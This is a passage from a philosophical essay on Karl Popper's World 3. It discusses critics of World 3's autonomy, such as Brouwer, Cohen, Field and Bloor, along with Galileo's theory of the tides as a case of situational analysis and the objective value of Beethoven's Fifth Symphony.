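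Bolzano came closer to what Popper wanted, because his "statements in themselves" can be true or false. Popper adopted them but thought Bolzano had never made clear how they were related to the rest of the world. Bolzano denied that they existed or were real, yet held that they did not depend on anyone stating them. Popper believed he had removed the difficulty by comparing World 3 to nests and webs, and by tracing it to the growth of human language. This explains how theories that people have stated come to exist, but it is much less helpful with statements that nobody has made, which were the ones that made Bolzano's view puzzling.

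Popper took from Frege the distinction between an act of thinking and its objective content, but Frege also thought that such contents were timeless. In a 1918 paper, Frege argued that the thought expressed by Pythagoras's theorem was true before anyone discovered it, just as a planet affects other planets before any astronomer sees it. Popper could not fully accept this, because he held that people had made World 3.

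Late in life, Popper wanted to give more credit to Heinrich Gomperz, a Viennese philosopher born in 1873. In a 1908 book, Gomperz clearly distinguished thought in the objective sense from thought in the subjective sense. He had learned from Edmund Husserl, who had learned from Bolzano and Frege but did not acknowledge Frege, so Gomperz was unaware of Frege's influence on him. Popper pointed out that the book was published in Jena, where Frege worked, ten years before Frege's paper on the third realm, and thought it quite likely that Frege knew it. But Popper himself quotes Frege making the same distinction in 1892, so Frege can hardly have got it from Gomperz. Popper also conceded that Gomperz eventually fell back on explaining contents by psychology.

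### Brouwer's constructions

Brouwer agreed with Popper that people make the numbers, but denied that the numbers are autonomous. In his view, called intuitionism, mathematics is something people do in their minds. We are aware of one moment following another, and from this awareness we construct first the numbers and then the rest of mathematics. We use words and symbols only afterwards, to tell others what we have constructed. A mathematical object exists only if somebody can construct it, and to assert a theorem is to assert that there is a proof of it.

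Brouwer therefore would not say that Goldbach's conjecture must be either true or false, since nobody has proved or refuted it. He could say that it either holds or fails for any particular even number, however large, because a finite search would give the answer. The disagreement with Popper is only about statements that cover infinitely many cases.

Popper admired this theory and agreed that mathematics is a human creation and that mathematicians are talking about something when they use their symbols, not just playing a game with marks on paper. But he rejected Brouwer's belief that intuition is an infallible guide. Brouwer had given up Kant's theory of space because of non-Euclidean geometry, and Popper replied that special relativity creates the same problem for Kant's theory of time. He admitted that Brouwer could fall back on each person's private experience of time, which relativity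 does not affect. Popper added that if everybody had the same pure intuition of space, it would be hard to understand why the Greeks had to wait so long for Euclid.

He thought it more important that skilled intuitionists sometimes disagree about whether a construction is acceptable. To settle this, they must state the construction in words and argue about it. Language then becomes part of mathematics, and the construction becomes a World 3 object that anyone can criticise. Popper supported this with a remark by the intuitionist Heyting: "It has proved not to be intuitively clear what is intuitively clear in mathematics." Heyting thought 2 + 2 = 4 more evident than 1002 + 2 = 1004, because we establish the second by reasoning about numbers in general rather than by counting.

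Popper was also willing to let intuitionists use as little logic as they liked in their proofs, since a proof from weaker assumptions is more secure. But he thought critics should use the strongest logic available, because a theory that survives strong criticism is better for it.

These are good arguments against the idea that mathematics is private and needs no language, but they do not show that Goldbach's conjecture is already true or false. Popper partly admitted this when he wrote that Brouwer must give up equating existence with construction "at least for problems". Brouwer could agree that Goldbach's problem exists, and that nobody intended it, without agreeing that it already has an answer. To show that it does, Popper had to rely on his claim that the facts about primes are hard facts that we cannot influence, and Brouwer would have asked him to justify that claim.

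### Made at a date, true at all times

If people invented numbers, there was a time before numbers, yet it sounds absurd to say that 17 was not prime until somebody learned to count. Some North American cicadas spend 13 or 17 years underground before they emerge. One explanation is that cicadas with these two cycles rarely emerge together and interbreed. Their cycles coincide only every 221 years, whereas cycles of 12 and 16 years would coincide every 48. If this is correct, the fact that 17 is prime affected cicadas long before anyone could count.

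Popper could answer that years and insects belong to World 1, and that people later invented numbers to describe them. He could give a better answer using chess, where a king and two knights cannot force checkmate against a lone king. Nobody could have said this about chess before chess existed, but it was always true that any game with those rules would have this feature. Similarly, people may have invented the rule of counting at some point, but they could never choose what follows from it.

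This makes sense of the claim that something can be both made and discovered, but it creates a difficulty for Popper. The rules may be human products, but their consequences are not, and are as timeless as anything in Frege. Popper seems to accept this when he calls the difference between odd and even numbers an "unavoidable" consequence of our creation. His World 3 then has a part that people made and a part that looks rather Platonic.

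Popper said that undiscovered theorems *exist* before anyone states them, but one of his own comparisons suggests a more modest view. A bacteriologist can prepare a dish in which a certain mould would thrive, and the dish is suitable whether or not any mould ever grows there. Similarly, it may be a fact about the rule of counting that a certain theorem follows from it, even if the theorem does not exist until somebody formulates it. Popper could have taken this view and kept autonomy, giving up only the unstated theories, which raise most of the difficulties in the next objection.

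### Does World 3 contain every statement?

In 1980 the Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen pointed out a problem with letting World 3 contain contradictory theories and all their consequences. By the ordinary rules of logic, a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose a theory implies both that the Earth moves and that it does not. Since it implies that the Earth moves, it also implies that either the Earth moves or the Moon is made of cheese. But it implies that the Earth does not move, so it must also imply that the Moon is made of cheese. The same argument works for any other statement, so World 3 would contain every statement. Popper could not dispute this logic, because he had used it himself in 1940 against philosophers who welcomed contradictions.

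Newton's theory contradicts Einstein's, but neither contradicts itself, so neither implies every statement when the two are considered separately. But some theories do contradict themselves, including Frege's. He spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the axioms were inconsistent. Popper gave failed theories a place in World 3, so Frege's system belongs there, and every statement is among its consequences.

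If World 3 includes theories that nobody has produced, it holds every statement, like the Library of Babel, even without the contradiction in Frege's axioms. This does not make every statement true, because being in World 3 does not imply truth, and a statement about cheese gains no support from following from Frege's axioms. But a collection that already holds everything cannot grow, so Popper needed a smaller World 3, containing only what people have actually put forward. The consequences of those theories can then be facts *about* them, just as a dish's suitability for mould is a fact about the dish.

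### Unplanned properties of physical things

Paul Feyerabend, who had studied with Popper and later became one of his fiercest critics, questioned in a 1974 review of *Objective Knowledge* whether autonomy showed that World 3 was irreducible. The objection is powerful because many ordinary physical objects are autonomous in Popper's sense. When the Millennium Bridge opened in London in June 2000, it swayed sideways under the crowds, and the engineers closed it two days later to find out why. People had made the bridge without choosing the swaying and had to discover its cause, but nobody concluded from this that the bridge belonged to a world beyond the physical one.

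Popper's own illustrations support the same objection. A path through the jungle and a garden are both World 1 objects, so if they are good examples of autonomy, autonomy cannot be what separates World 3 from World 1. This also weakens his argument from autonomy in the essay on reduction.

Engineers can explain why a bridge sways by describing its materials and the people walking on it, but nobody explains why there are infinitely many primes by describing brains or ink. Euclid's proof mentions only numbers. So Popper's case for irreducibility has to rest on the kind of explanation mathematics gives, and on the fact that this explanation isn't about any physical object. Both depend on the assumption that there are numbers to explain.

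### Mathematics without numbers

The American philosopher Hartry Field denied that numbers exist. The best-known argument for their existence, due to W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam, is that physicists cannot state their theories without them. In *Science Without Numbers* (1980), Field tried to show that physical theories can be stated without referring to numbers.

Field argued first that mathematics can be useful without being true. If there are three cats and two dogs in a room, arithmetic tells us that there are at least five animals. But we could reach the same conclusion without numbers, by saying that there is a cat, and another cat, and so on, and that no cat is a dog. Field held that any conclusion about the physical world that follows from physical premises with the help of mathematics also follows without it, although the reasoning may be hopelessly long. He then restated Newton's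 theory of gravity without numbers, replacing measured distances with direct comparisons between points of space and time, such as that one point lies between two others, or that two points are as far apart as another two.

Critics have objected that Field needs as many points as there are real numbers, which is too many for anyone who wants to assume that fewer things exist. They also doubt that his method will work for quantum mechanics. If his points do exist, the physical world is infinite, contrary to what Popper assumed.

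Field denies that numbers exist and treats mathematical statements like statements about characters in a novel. It is true in Dickens's story that Oliver Twist lived in London, and true in the story of arithmetic that 2 + 2 = 4. Taken literally, Goldbach's conjecture is true because there are no even numbers to violate it, while the theorem that there are infinitely many primes is false. Field can say that mathematicians really want to know whether Goldbach's conjecture follows from the accepted principles of arithmetic. If it does, that is something they discover rather than choose, so Field's view still keeps much of what Popper meant by autonomy.

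Field has more difficulty if the accepted principles do not settle Goldbach's conjecture. Dickens never tells us Oliver's blood group, so there is no fact about what it is. But even if no principle settles the conjecture, it still seems that either some even number is a counterexample or none is. Field later suggested that the physical world might help here. For instance, if time goes on for ever, this could fix what we mean by a finite number of steps, and so what counts as a number. But it would be surprising if the truth about primes depended on how long the universe lasts, and Popper's view is more natural on this point.

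### Niiniluoto's defence

The fullest reply to Popper's critics is *World 3: A Critical Defence* (2006), by the Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto. He accepts that World 3 is real and that people made it, but he does not share Popper's belief that mind and body are distinct things that act on each other. As an emergent materialist, he thinks that minds developed from matter and culture from minds, and that each has features of its own but still depends on what came before.

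This position deals well with the worry about dates. If theories and numbers are cultural products, they had a beginning and could presumably end if every mind and record disappeared. Only the facts about what follows from what need to be timeless, as with chess. The position also makes Cohen's objection easier to answer, because a World 3 that depends on what people have done need not include every statement anyone might have made.

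Feyerabend's objection is also much weaker here, though partly because Niiniluoto claims less. A materialist has to show only that we cannot explain a theory's properties by describing its embodiments, and Euclid's proof is a reasonable example. He need not show that the theory is something beyond the physical world in Popper's sense. A milder physicalist could agree with nearly all of this.

Field is harder to answer, because he will say that people have made up a story about numbers without making any numbers. But Popper included stories in World 3 from the beginning, along with theories and symphonies. To reject World 3 altogether, Field would have to explain away stories such as *Oliver Twist* as well as numbers. And if arithmetic is a story, many people can tell it in different words and languages, and they keep finding things in it that none of them put there.

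## Galileo's theory of the tides: how to explain a thinker's work

Galileo believed that the tides proved that the Earth moves. The Earth does move, but his theory of the tides was wrong. Popper made this mistake the central example of "On the Theory of the Objective Mind", his 1968 paper on how we understand what other people have thought. He argued that a historian should explain a theory by reconstructing the problem its author was trying to solve. Popper thought this problem, which belongs to World 3, explained much more than the author's temperament did.

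### Water in a moving barge

Galileo wrote out his theory of the tides in 1616 and returned to it in Day Four, the last part of his *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632). Barges used to carry fresh water to Venice. When a barge slowed suddenly, the water ran forward and rose at the bow, and when it sped up, the water rose at the stern. Galileo thought the sea behaves like water in a very large barge.

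The Earth turns on its axis as it travels round the Sun. At midnight the two motions carry a place on the surface in the same direction, so their speeds add, and at noon they carry it in opposite directions. In modern figures, the Earth orbits at about 30 kilometres a second, and its rotation moves a point on the equator at about 0.46 kilometres a second. A sea on the equator therefore slows by nearly a kilometre a second between midnight and noon, and regains that speed by the next midnight. Galileo concluded that this change in speed must make the water slosh back and forth.

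On its own, this would produce one high tide a day, always at the same hour. Most coasts have two, about 12 hours and 25 minutes apart. Galileo explained the extra tide by saying that water, once disturbed, keeps swinging at a rate that depends on the length and depth of the sea. But his explanation does not account for why high tide comes about 50 minutes later each day, in step with the Moon.

The mechanics are wrong as well. The Earth moves along its orbit with velocity **V**, and its rotation gives a point on the equator an additional velocity **v**. The speed of the point is the length of **V** + **v**, which does rise and fall. But **V** hardly changes in a day, so nearly all the point's acceleration comes from the change in **v**, as if the Earth were spinning in place. This acceleration has a constant size and always points towards the Earth's centre. Even at dawn, when the point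 is losing speed fastest, the acceleration points straight down, so it cannot push water along a sea.

Newton explained the main cause of the tides in 1687. The Moon pulls the near side of the Earth more strongly than the centre, and the centre more strongly than the far side. This stretches the oceans into two bulges, and most places pass through both each day. The Sun has a similar effect, a little less than half as strong.

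Popper thought some critics were unfair to say that Galileo had contradicted his own principle that people shut in a ship's cabin cannot tell whether the ship is at rest or moving steadily. The principle does not cover rotation, which has mechanical effects. Léon Foucault demonstrated one in 1851 with a pendulum whose swing slowly turned as the Earth rotated beneath it. But Galileo's theory of the tides also needed the Earth's orbital motion, and the critics were right about that part because the motion is very nearly steady over a single day.

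### Temperament or problem?

Arthur Koestler, in *The Sleepwalkers* (1959), thought that Galileo's theory of the tides was so bad that only psychology could explain it. Such an explanation could draw on Galileo's quarrels with two Jesuits, Christoph Scheiner over sunspots and Orazio Grassi over comets, and on his ridicule of Kepler for believing that the Moon caused the tides. Popper mentioned explanations that appealed to ambition, jealousy, aggressiveness and a wish to create a stir, and said that they became superfluous once one understood Galileo's problem.

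Galileo's immediate problem was to explain the tides, but he cared about it because it bore on whether Copernicus was right that the Earth moves. His telescope observations of Jupiter's moons and the phases of Venus supported Copernicus's geometrical model of the heavens, but he still wanted a physical proof. His own arguments had made one hard to find. Smith (2014), in *Philosophy 167*, a lecture course at Tufts University, points to the opening of Day Four, where Galileo says that events on land would look the same whether the Earth or the heavens moved. Only the sea, which is vast and not fixed to the globe like its solid parts, might behave differently. Palmieri (1998), in *Re-examining Galileo's Theory of Tides*, finds that the theory was uppermost in Galileo's mind throughout his career because he expected it to give the Copernican system its physical foundation.

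Popper gave two reasons why Galileo would not use the Moon to explain the tides. First, Galileo opposed astrology, and the idea that the Moon influenced the sea sounded like astrology. Popper (2001), in *All Life is Problem Solving*, says Galileo dismissed Kepler for being an astrologer. Second, Galileo thought circular motion continued by itself, so the planets needed no force to keep them going, and this seemed to rule out one heavenly body acting on another. Popper thought Galileo was right to push this simple physics as far as it would go, to find out where it failed.

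The case is a good test of Popper's claim, in the third of his 1967 theses, that we learn more about producers from their products than about products from their producers. The claim sounds backwards, because a producer causes the product and we usually explain things by their causes. Popper replied that scientists ordinarily work from effects to causes. They have to know what the effect is before they can look for its cause.

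Ambition may explain why Galileo wanted to publish a striking theory of the tides, but an equally ambitious man could have published a different one. To explain why Galileo chose his theory, a historian has to know what it says and what it was meant to prove. Similarly, James Watson badly wanted to beat Linus Pauling to the structure of DNA, and Pauling wanted to win too. Their rivalry helps to explain why they hurried, but not why Watson and Francis Crick proposed the correct double helix in 1953 and Pauling a mistaken structure with three strands.

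Popper's general claim is still too strong. We cannot learn from Day Four which books Galileo had read, or that Cardinal Bellarmine had written in 1615 that theologians would have to reconsider the relevant passages of Scripture if anyone proved that the Earth moved. Bellarmine's letter gave Galileo another reason to want a physical proof, and historians learn of it by studying Galileo's life.

### How to build a situation

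Popper called his method *situational analysis*. He had worked it out for the social sciences, and he explained it most fully in a 1963 Harvard lecture that did not appear in print until 1994. His standard example was Richard, a pedestrian who takes an erratic path across a busy road. O'Gorman (2008), in *Popper and Economic Methodology*, goes through the example in detail. The method runs roughly as follows:

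1. Decide what needs explaining. Here it is the zigzag path, taken as something that anybody in Richard's place might do.
2. Describe the relevant physical things, such as parked cars and moving traffic. The make of their engines does not matter.
3. Add the relevant institutions, such as traffic signals and the rules of the road.
4. Give Richard an aim, to get across, and the knowledge he needs, such as how to read the signals. Leave out whatever else is in his head. He may be thinking about Fermat's last theorem.
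5. Assume that he acts appropriately to this situation, and see whether the zigzag follows. Popper called this assumption the *rationality principle*.
6. If the zigzag does not follow, change the description of the situation and keep the principle.

Galileo's aim was to prove physically that the Earth moves. His knowledge included Copernicus's model and his own work on motion. He was limited by what he would accept as a physical cause.

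Popper admitted that the rationality principle is not strictly true. For example, a flustered driver may keep trying to park where there is no space. The sixth step therefore looks suspicious, because Popper had criticised Marxists for protecting their theory by changing other assumptions. The economist Wade Hands concluded that situational analysis hardly counts as science by Popper's own standard. O'Gorman replies that scientists always have to choose which assumption to blame when a prediction fails, and that Popper's rule leaves the description of the situation open to testing. This reply is fair only if there is independent evidence for the description, because otherwise a historian could make any blunder look sensible by inventing a belief that would explain it.

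Independent evidence about Galileo contradicts part of Popper's reconstruction. Galileo cast horoscopes for his daughters and for patrons, so he was not simply an opponent of astrology. He also let the Moon affect the tides indirectly. To explain why the tides vary over the month, he suggested that the Earth and Moon travel round the Sun together slightly faster at new moon than at full moon. His physics therefore allowed some influence of one heavenly body on another, but he refused to accept that the Moon attracted the water. These objections to Popper's history also show that a situational analysis is testable.

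They also don't explain why Galileo went on believing a theory that tied the tides to the Sun, when sailors had long known that the tides follow the Moon. Gorton (2006), in *Karl Popper and the Social Sciences*, recommends always starting from the assumption that people acted rationally, and turning to psychology when rational explanations fail. He gives wishful thinking as an example, and Galileo, who had hoped for decades to prove that the Earth moves, may plausibly have been guilty of it. Gorton adds that situational analysis cannot fully explain where people's beliefs and desires come from. If he is right, Popper showed that psychology explains less of Galileo's theory than Koestler thought, but not that it is superfluous.

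### The emperor's edict

R. G. Collingwood, an Oxford philosopher and archaeologist of Roman Britain, had a similar method. In *The Idea of History* (1946, revised 1993), he imagined a historian reading an edict in the Theodosian Code, a collection of Roman laws. To understand it, the historian must see the situation as the emperor saw it, consider the alternatives and the reasons for choosing between them, and so go through the emperor's decision again. Collingwood called this re-enacting the emperor's thought.

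Popper agreed about the situation but not about the re-enactment. He allowed that reliving the decision might help a historian to check an analysis by intuition, but he thought the analysis itself was essential. It is a conjecture about the emperor's reasoning, not a repetition of it, and can omit some of the emperor's thoughts and include things he never thought of. Other historians can argue for or against the analysis, whereas they cannot inspect a colleague's private experience.

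Popper also argued that we can analyse situations even when re-enactment is impossible. An act may be too cruel or too heroic for the historian to relive, or a discovery may be far beyond the historian's ability. This is a strong argument against the view that understanding requires sharing another person's feelings. Persson asks whether a historian would need a tyrant's cruelty to understand a tyrant. But he also says that only a mathematician can properly understand the history of mathematics, and following a proof does seem to mean thinking it through for oneself.

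Collingwood would not have accepted the argument about feelings, since he held that historians can re-enact thoughts but not sensations. He said that if Euclid thought two angles were equal, and someone today thinks so for the same reasons, that person is performing the same act of thought again. Popper could say more simply that there are two acts, centuries apart, with one content. This keeps most of what Collingwood wanted without the odd idea that an act can happen twice. Persson points out that Collingwood was also critical of psychology, and finds it unclear how much the two men disagreed. They seem to differ mainly in how they would check a result. Collingwood's historian has to succeed in thinking the emperor's thought, while Popper's has to produce an account that stands up to criticism.

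Popper therefore saw no deep division between the sciences and the humanities. O'Gorman contrasts him with Friedrich Schleiermacher and Wilhelm Dilthey. Schleiermacher thought that the reader of a text should reconstruct its author's mind. Dilthey extended this approach to the study of human affairs in general and thought it unlike physics. Popper replied that scholars who restore a damaged text and physicists who study radioactivity both make guesses and try to refute them.

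### Bloor: World 3 as society in disguise

David Bloor, a sociologist of science at Edinburgh, argued that historians do not need a third world to reconstruct what Galileo's contemporaries knew, disputed and ruled out. In "Popper's Mystification of Objective Knowledge" (1974), a review of *Objective Knowledge*, he said that Popper had described something real but given it the wrong name. *Popper "Demystified"* (1980), a hostile reply by Grove, a political scientist who had attended Popper's lectures in 1946, sets out Bloor's argument.

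Bloor thought that the third world, with its mysterious region and unusual kinds of object, echoed the myths and metaphors of Jewish and Christian theology, but he did not call it nonsense. He took from Marx the idea that metaphysical systems describe real social relations in a disguised form. Replacing each mysterious term with a social one removes the disguise. Bloor replaced "the third world" with "the social world" and claimed that Popper's scheme still worked, with society alongside matter and minds.

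Much of what Popper said about World 3 still holds if, as in Bloor's reading, World 3 is society. People make a society, as they make World 3, but none of them controls it. It affects the physical world only through what people think and do. Knowledge without a knower becomes the state of a discipline at a given time. Physics is what physicists know, and the class of physicists is not itself a physicist. Popper's remark that studying World 3 helps us understand minds, but not the reverse, becomes the claim that psychology owes more to sociology than sociology owes to psychology. His examples of objective knowledge fit as well, since a "branch of learning" and the "present state" of a subject sound like descriptions of a community. Grove concedes that the examples can be read this way.

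Bloor concluded that the objectivity of knowledge consists in its being the accepted belief of a social group, that reasoning logically means following the group's rules for correct procedure, and that the authority of truth is the authority of society. He held that people disguise this because groups that feel threatened treat their knowledge as sacred and protect it from scientific study. Butterflies and Wheels, in *Blore Moor I Mean More Bloor*, suggests a more ordinary explanation, that scientists doubt whether sociologists can assess the substance of physics or geology.

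Grove complains that Bloor inverted Popper's view, since Popper introduced World 3 partly to keep knowledge separate from society. But Bloor (1984), in *A Sociological Theory of Objectivity*, says he never meant to be faithful to Popper's intentions. He found it amusing that defenders of objective knowledge appealed to Popper's subjective intentions. Bloor was right about this, because by Popper's own method we should judge a theory by what it says and implies, whatever its author meant.

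Grove's better reply is that agreement does not make anything objective. Popper spoke of criticism that anyone can carry out, and a single critic may be right when everyone else is wrong. People may also misunderstand their own theories. Grove's example is Einstein, who at first mistakenly took his principle of covariance to show that all motion is relative. In 1917 Erich Kretschmann pointed out that almost any theory can be written to satisfy the principle, and Einstein accepted this.

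A whole community can make the same kind of mistake. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood drew a map on which Kempe's method failed. The method would presumably have failed on that map in 1885 too, if anyone had tried it. But if being valid just meant being accepted, Kempe's proof would have been valid until 1890 and invalid afterwards.

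Bloor took his answer from Wittgenstein. A rule does not determine how it should be applied, and any list of its past applications is consistent with many ways of going on. He thought one way is correct because of a shared pattern of behaviour and judgement that comes before any explicit rule. When Bloor first gave his 1984 paper, as a lecture in October 1982, a philosopher objected afterwards that a proposition is simply right or wrong, full stop. Bloor answered in a note to the printed version that the full stop is a social institution, since people stop arguing when their community treats a matter as settled.

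This account does not deal with Kempe's case, though it explains well how disputes end and may even explain how words and rules get their meaning. Kempe's readers judged proofs in the same way as Heawood, but they had overlooked what that way of judging committed them to. If the community's practice already implied that the proof failed, then what it implied differed from what the community accepted. That difference is most of what Popper meant by autonomy. Bloor could insist that nothing was settled until mathematicians responded to Heawood, but then Heawood did not find a mistake, and it is hard to say what he found instead.

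Bloor has a better case when he turns from validity to history. Galileo rejected the Moon's attraction as an occult power, though no theorem required him to. He shared that attitude with many others who wanted to explain nature by mechanical causes, and a sociologist may be able to explain why it spread. Popper himself included institutions in his description of a situation. Bloor and Popper also agree, against Koestler, that we should not explain true theories by reasons and false ones by their authors' faults. In Popper's account, Galileo had much the same kind of reasons for his mistaken theory of the tides as for his correct views on Jupiter's moons.

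### Logic and history

The example of the tides contains both logic and history, and Popper did not always keep them apart. Grigoriev (2008), in *Objectivity of Knowledge and Autonomy of the Cultural World*, uses a distinction from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce to describe the difficulty. Some developments happen by necessity, as when a scholar has to admit that his theory contradicts itself. Others happen because somebody sees promise in a thing and takes care of it, as when a trainer picks out a young horse.

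Grigoriev says that if World 3 develops only in the first way, its undiscovered parts are just the consequences of existing theories that nobody has yet worked out. World 3 would then be static, although Popper insisted that it changes. Grigoriev finds a different view in Popper's remark that our theories form a horizon within which experiences make sense, and that a surprising experience can force us to rebuild that horizon. On this view, each period has its own possibilities, and some of them may disappear when the horizon changes.

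Galileo's theory implied one main tide a day as soon as he stated it, but it did not imply Newton's theory of gravity. Popper said that without Galileo's attempt to explain the tides, we might never have found out that his physics was too narrow and that something like Newton's attraction was needed. This is a historical claim that logic alone cannot settle, and it is doubtful because Kepler had already proposed that the Moon attracts the sea.

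Grigoriev thinks that Popper distrusted personal judgement too much to make good use of the second picture. Popper freed theories from natural causes but then tried to govern them by strict rules of criticism. Scientists can use such rules to reject a refuted theory, but not to choose which new one deserves years of work. Peirce thought that scientists should nurture their ideas rather than judge them coldly. Popper sometimes came close to this view, as when he said that scientists act on beliefs about what is promising, but he did little to develop it.

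Grigoriev thinks a field of research contains real possibilities that nobody has noticed, but that there may be no method for recognising them in advance. One person may be right against the majority, and only a later community can confirm it. He therefore thinks the integrity of researchers is probably the best guarantee of objectivity we have. Grigoriev gives the community a larger role than Popper did, without equating its agreement with truth. Galileo's search for a mechanical effect of the Earth's motion was promising, as Foucault's pendulum eventually showed, but in 1632 he could not have used any rule of criticism to work out that he should look for it in a pendulum and not in the sea.

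## Beethoven's Fifth Symphony: the reality and value of works of art

In Michigan, Popper opened his case for World 3 with Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. Unlike Galileo's theory of the tides, a symphony cannot be false, because it makes no claim about the world. But Popper thought that the symphony exists in addition to its scores, performances and listeners' experiences, and that it may be objectively great although nobody can measure greatness.

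### Scores, experiences or something else

The physicalist in Popper's lecture accepts that the scores, performances, recordings and brain traces of Beethoven's Fifth exist, but denies that there is a symphony besides these. The dualist adds the experience of listening. He admits that an anaesthetic would end the experience, but argues that people who travel miles to a concert and buy a seat they can hardly afford do so for the experience, not for the events in their brains. Popper agreed that the physical things and the experiences exist, but thought that the symphony itself exists too and that both views had left it out.

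Elsewhere Popper described Mozart's *Jupiter* Symphony as something that people can interpret in performance. He distinguished it from the score, which is only a conventional code for sounds, from what Mozart imagined while writing it, and from its performances, whether taken singly or together. He would not even identify it with the class of all possible performances, since some would be better than others and none would be ideal. He said that one has to hear the symphony repeatedly, in different interpretations, to grasp its depth.

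This shows that no single item on the physicalist's list is the symphony. The Fifth would survive the loss of any one of them, as *Hamlet* survives the burning of one copy. But a species also survives the death of any one member, and few people conclude from this that a species is partly non-physical. Popper therefore needed a further argument, which he looked for in the difference between good and bad performances.

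### Better and worse performances

Popper took it to be a fact that some performances of the Fifth are better than others. The best performance is not always the one closest to the score, which rules out the easy physical explanation. One of the best may contain a slip, a clumsy one may get every note right, and some performances without slips are better than others. Popper thought that a physicalist could say only that people, or perhaps musicians, make approving remarks about the better ones, and a dualist only that people enjoy them more. Neither could say that people enjoyed a performance *because* it was marvellous, still less that it was marvellous although few people appreciated it. Popper thought that both remarks make sense and may well be true.

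In *Languages of Art* (1968), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman required a performance of a work to comply completely with the score. A miserable performance without mistakes is then a performance of the Fifth, and a brilliant one with a single wrong note is not. Goodman accepted this result, though Popper's example makes it look strange. He argued that if one wrong note never matters, we can go on changing one note at a time until Beethoven's Fifth becomes "Three Blind Mice". In the 1970s Nicholas Wolterstorff suggested a less strict view, comparing works of music with species. A lion that has lost a leg is still a lion, though a defective one, and a performance with a wrong note is likewise a defective performance of the Fifth. This leaves the boundary between performances of the Fifth and other performances vague, as most boundaries are. It also does not help with Popper's harder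 case, the dull performance with no wrong notes.

The weakness in Popper's argument is that it concerns performances. A performance happens at a particular place and time, and the physicalist already accepts that it exists. Popper calls it a World 3 object that is also physically realised, but his opponent accepts only the physical realisation.

The history of the Fifth provides a better argument. It was first performed in Vienna on 22 December 1808, in a bitterly cold theatre, during a concert of about four hours. The orchestra had rehearsed too little and had to stop and restart another piece. By most accounts the audience heard a poor performance of a great symphony. The performance and the symphony therefore cannot be the same thing, and a judgement about the symphony is not a judgement about that evening's sounds. A physicalist might compare the symphony to a good recipe that a cook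 has ruined. That seems right, but a recipe also has many copies, and the physicalist still has to explain what they are copies of.

He has a stronger reply on value, because he isn't limited to counting approving remarks. A performance may have a tendency to move attentive listeners who know the style, even if that night's audience was too cold to notice, just as a medicine can be effective although nobody has taken it. David Hume proposed something similar in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), where the standard is the joint verdict of critics with delicate perception, practice, wide experience and no prejudice. This account makes sense of both of Popper's remarks and requires only sounds and listeners, but Popper did not consider it.

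### Listeners as iron filings

Popper admitted that listeners' reactions may be our only way of judging a work. He compared them to iron filings, which line up along a magnetic field and make it visible. The public's reactions reveal the quality of a work in the same way, though he added that the public is "certainly not a very reliable indicator". If talk about a great symphony is really about how people react, then talk about a strong magnetic field should be about how filings behave. Some philosophers have accepted that conclusion, and have even treated tables and stones as nothing more than permanent possibilities of sensation. Popper thought they were wrong about stones, and that his opponents were wrong about symphonies for the same reason.

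The comparison shows that greatness need not be subjective just because we lack an instrument to measure it, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that greatness is objective. A magnet also turns a compass needle, bends a beam of electrons and produces a current in a moving wire, and Maxwell's equations connect these effects. If only filings responded to magnets, and they pointed in different directions in different centuries, physicists would have less reason to believe in the field. In a story Hume takes from *Don Quixote*, two men taste the same wine, and one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and a key on a leather strap is found at the bottom. No similar discovery will confirm a listener's judgment of the Fifth.

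Musical taste does change in this way. In 1817 Beethoven published metronome marks for his first eight symphonies, including 108 half-notes a minute for the first movement of the Fifth. Many twentieth-century conductors took the movement more slowly. Since the 1980s conductors such as Roger Norrington have kept much closer to Beethoven's tempo, and some listeners who like the result now find the older recordings ponderous. If there are only shared standards, a slow performance is good by one standard and poor by another, and there is no further question of which standard is right. Popper's view requires that one of the standards could be wrong.

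Musicians who argue about the tempo of the first movement point out what happens to the opening four-note figure at each speed, or how the movement holds together, and sometimes they change one another's minds. They can do this because they are all talking about the same notes, and anyone can listen for what a critic describes. Popper's argument therefore supports the existence of a public object with features that a whole audience may have missed, but it does not show that the work is greater than well-prepared listeners would find it.

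### Bach, Beethoven and self-expression

Music mattered more to Popper's philosophy than the few pages on it in the Michigan lecture suggest. In his autobiography, he traces the distinction between World 2 and World 3 back to an idea he had as a teenager, in about 1920. He loved both Bach and Beethoven, and was shocked that they had opposite attitudes to their own work. As he saw it, Bach forgot himself and served the music, while Beethoven used music to express himself, which in his despair may have been the only way he could go on living. Popper called these attitudes "objective" and "subjective", and was glad to find years later that Albert Schweitzer had used the same words in his book on Bach. He came to think that he had greatly exaggerated the difference between the two composers.

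Popper never gave up the conclusion he drew from it, that art is not essentially self-expression. Everything we do expresses our inner state, including the way we cough or blow our nose, and a lion's walk expresses the lion. So self-expression cannot distinguish art from other activities. He also thought the self-expression theory did harm, because it encouraged artists to consider themselves more important than their work.

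Popper traced the theory to Plato's *Ion*, in which a god inspires the poet and the poet's frenzy spreads to the audience. Without the god, the artist has to inspire himself, which Popper called "a kind of theology without God". He also enjoyed Plato's joke about Ion, a professional reciter. Ion claims to be out of his mind when he performs, yet admits that he watches the audience closely because he will lose money if they laugh instead of crying.

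In Popper's account, a composer's feelings come from the music, the reverse of the usual view. The *St Matthew Passion* arouses strong emotions, and Bach no doubt felt them because of the music he had written. Had it not moved him, he would presumably have thrown it away. A composer can therefore use his feelings to test a piece, as Beethoven did when he rewrote what dissatisfied him. The piece is an attempt to solve a problem, such as finding a good subject for a fugue and a second melody to set against it. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that Popper thought great art was anchored "in inherited problems and stylistic traditions".

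The argument from coughs fails against Collingwood, whom Popper names as one of his targets. In *The Principles of Art* (1938), Collingwood distinguished expressing an emotion from betraying it, as someone does by turning pale with fear. An artist who expresses fear begins with a confused feeling and finds out what it is by working on the poem or the tune. This resembles the interaction between artist and work that Popper described. Their actual disagreement was over where the work exists. Collingwood thought that a tune could be complete in the composer's head and that the written notes only helped other people reconstruct it.

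Beethoven's life counts against the simpler theory that composers express what they feel. In October 1802, as he was losing his hearing, he wrote the despairing letter to his brothers known as the Heiligenstadt Testament. At about the same time he was finishing the Second Symphony, one of his most cheerful works.

### The deaf physicist

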